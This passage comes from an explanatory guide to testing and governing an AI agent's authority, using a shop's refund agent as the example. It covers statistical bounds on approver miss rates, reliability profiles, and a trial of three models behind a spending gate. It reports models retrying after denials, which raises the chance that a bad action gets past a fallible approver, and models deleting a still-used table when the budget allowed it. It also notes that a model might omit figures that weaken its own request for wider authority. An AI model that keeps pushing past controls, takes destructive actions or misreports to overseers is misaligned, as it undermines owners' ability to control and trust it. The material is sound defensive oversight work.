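Suppose the shop's model approver refuses all of 1,000 bad letters. Its miss rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.3%

After *n* trials without a miss, the upper bound on the miss rate is roughly 3/*n*. The engineer would need about 30,000 such trials to bring the bound down to one in 10,000. Human approvers can't be tested that many times. If the owner gets one planted request a month and catches all twelve in a year, her miss rate could still be as high as 22%.

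When a test does find misses, the uncertainty runs in both directions. Auto mode's 17% miss rate, for example, represents about 9 misses in 52 cases. A standard method, the Wilson interval, gives the range

(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p̂* is the measured rate and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *p̂* = 9/52 and *n* = 52, the range is 9.4% to 29.7%. Four times as many cases with the same miss rate would narrow it to about 13% to 23%. A designer who compares two approvers on 50 cases each will often be unable to tell which is better.

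Both calculations assume independent trials. The 160 test inputs in *Same Operation, Different Permission* come from only 40 scenarios, and a guard that misunderstands a scenario may well fail on all four versions of it. With no errors, 160 independent trials would give an upper bound on the error rate of about 1.9%, but 40 would give about 7%. For the same reason, a thousand rewordings of one planted delivery note are closer to one independent trial than to a thousand.

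They also assume that future cases resemble the tested ones. Suppose all 1,000 trials of the refund code use pounds, and the shop then starts selling in Japan. Yen prices have no equivalent of pence, so code that multiplies every price by 100 would get every yen refund wrong. The 0.3% bound would still be correct for refunds in pounds, but it wouldn't apply to yen, however many more trials were run in pounds.

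*Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* makes the same distinction. With no false alarms in 10,000 samples, the upper bound on its false-alarm rate was 0.038%, but those samples came from templates the designers had in mind. The researchers therefore had ten language models write new samples to test the gate on unfamiliar material. The choice of cases can greatly affect the result. Ji and colleagues measured a miss rate far above 17% for auto mode when they wrote deliberately ambiguous requests. Attackers will look for cases that a test left out.

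### A claim with conditions that void it

A test result is therefore only useful alongside a description of what somebody tested. Hsu and colleagues propose a standard form for this, the Agent Reliability Profile. Each profile makes a claim about one deployed agent, limited by

*S* = (*T*, *O*, *A*⁺, *A*⁻, *C*)

*T* is the level of autonomy, from T0 (suggestions only) to T4 (acting within fixed limits without approval at the time). *O* is the setting, including the job, the data and the customers. *A*⁺ and *A*⁻ are the permitted and prohibited actions, sorted into the group's twelve classes, and *C* is the set of controls around the agent. The profile adds the evidence, the minimum results, an expiry date, and the changes that would void the claim.

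Each part can be tested. The claim about actions is false if the agent's credentials allow something on the prohibited list, which an access audit can reveal. The claim about controls is false if a documented limit is missing from the running software.

Profiles have three levels of assurance. At the lowest, the company describes the agent from its own documents and settings. At the middle level, the company tests the agent, and at the highest, a qualified outsider tests it. The company can reach different levels for autonomy, setting, actions and controls, but the overall level is the lowest of the four. Even an excellent audit of a bank's credentials therefore can't raise its overall level if its approval process is untested.

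The shop's agent doesn't fit one level of autonomy, because rules release its small refunds and a person releases the large ones. The owner would do better to write a claim for each group of operations. For small refunds it might read:

| Part | The shop's claim |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Fixed rules release refunds of up to £50, and no person approves them (T4) |
| Setting | Logged-in customers, orders in pounds, payments by card |
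| Permitted | Read the customer's own orders, propose a refund |
| Prohibited | Pay a different card, delete records, edit rules, create agents |
| Controls | Code builds the amount, a separate service holds the credential, refunds stop at £2,000 in 24 hours |
| Void if | The model, harness, tools, credentials, gate code or currencies change |
| Expires | After three months |

Hsu and colleagues would also void a claim if the agent's work moved to a new setting, the agent gained a more consequential type of action, or someone removed an important control. In their example of a bank's payments agent, the supplier releases a new model version, and the bank suspends the profile until it has repeated the tests. Their sample claims last one month at most.

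This format is sensible, but nobody yet knows how well it works. The proposal is a draft, and the group has yet to establish whether different reviewers would classify an agent the same way, how many repeat tests are needed, and which results predict real incidents. Companies also have a reason to describe their own agents favourably. For a small shop, the most valuable part is probably the one-page list of voiding conditions.

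### Three models behind one contract

That list includes changing the model, even though the gate contains no model. Chen's live trial helps explain why. Three models, GPT-4.1 mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-5.4 mini, worked on a real database behind the same gate, which used Chen's system of reserves and a fixed budget. One task was to retire a table that looked unused but wasn't, and the other was to clear out old rows. Chen ran each combination of model, task and gate setting five times, for 150 runs.

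With a low budget, the gate prevented the loss in all 30 runs, which follows from the design because the budget was too small to cover the harmful actions. The models differed in what they did after a denial. The table shows how many more proposals requiring a reserve each model made, on average, after the gate first denied one of its proposals.

| Model | Retiring the table | Clearing old rows |
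|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The most persistent model on one task was the least persistent on the other. Each figure comes from five runs, so the exact values are uncertain, and Chen doesn't present them as a ranking. But the results suggest that we can't predict how a model will behave on one task from a test on another.

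Persistence matters little when fixed rules would deny every version of the request, but it matters more when an approver can make mistakes. If an approver misses 10% of bad requests and the agent tries three more times after a refusal, the chance that at least one of those tries gets through is about 27%, assuming the decisions are independent. Persistence also adds to the approver's workload. In a version of the table task that sent denied deletions to a person, DeepSeek-V3.1 caused 1.8 approval requests per run and GPT-5.4 mini caused 3.0. At those rates, switching from DeepSeek-V3.1 to GPT-5.4 mini would give the approver two-thirds more requests to read under the same rules.

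When the budget was large enough to allow the deletion, both GPT models deleted the table in all five runs. DeepSeek-V3.1 deleted it in two runs and never proposed the deletion in the other three. A permission that has caused no trouble for a year may therefore be safe only because the current model doesn't use it.

After the model changes, the engineer can skip retesting fixed rules that haven't changed, but should repeat the tests of the agent and its approvers. These include task completion, behaviour after a denial, the number of approval requests, and how often the approvers miss the new model's mistakes. Until the results are in, the owner can lower the spending limits or send more actions to a person.

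### Widening and narrowing authority

Giving an agent more authority sometimes makes the system safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred, and shows that safety can peak well before the guard sends every action for review. An owner who lets rules release routine refunds has more attention left for reviewing deletions.

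She should widen authority for one operation at a time, and only when all of these hold:

1. The suite, replay and trial meet the minimums she set before seeing any results.
2. Approvers rarely refuse this kind of request and reliably catch planted bad ones.
3. The shop could afford the loss if a fault used up the whole of the new limit.
4. She can restore the old limit immediately.

For the refund cap, that might mean moving to £75 for a month before trying £100.

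Tightening a limit on the agent should require much less evidence than loosening one, because a limit that is too tight usually causes some delay and annoys a few customers. If the gate executes even one action that its rules forbid, or if a voiding condition occurs, something is broken and the agent should stop. An approver who misses a deletion planted as a test should get fewer requests to review, or a second person should also review them.

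One bad refund is different, because the owner accepted some misses when she chose fixed rules. With the invented refund figures used earlier, 1,000 proposals would include 20 bad ones, and 5 of those would get past the rules. Ten misses would be a reason to tighten the rules, since chance alone would produce that many only about 3% of the time.

| Change | Who may make it |
|---|---|
| Pause the agent or lower a limit | The owner, an approver or monitoring code, at once |
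| Raise a limit, add a permission or remove a prohibition | The owner, after the tests |
| Change the tests or the minimum results | The owner, but in a larger company not the team that wants wider authority |
| Suggest any of these | Anyone, including the agent |

Software settings don't always follow this division. In AWS's gateway, an administrator can move a rule from enforcement back to trial mode with one command. This narrows what the agent can do if the rule is a permission and widens it if the rule is a prohibition, so the right to use that command should depend on the type of rule.

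The agent may be the first to detect that a limit is too tight, and it can draft a request to change it. Code should supply the figures, because a model might leave out those that weaken its request. If the agent reports that the £50 cap delayed forty customers last month, the owner should see that count from the gate's log, next to the number of bad refunds the cap stopped. She then either changes the cap from her administrator account or leaves it as it is.
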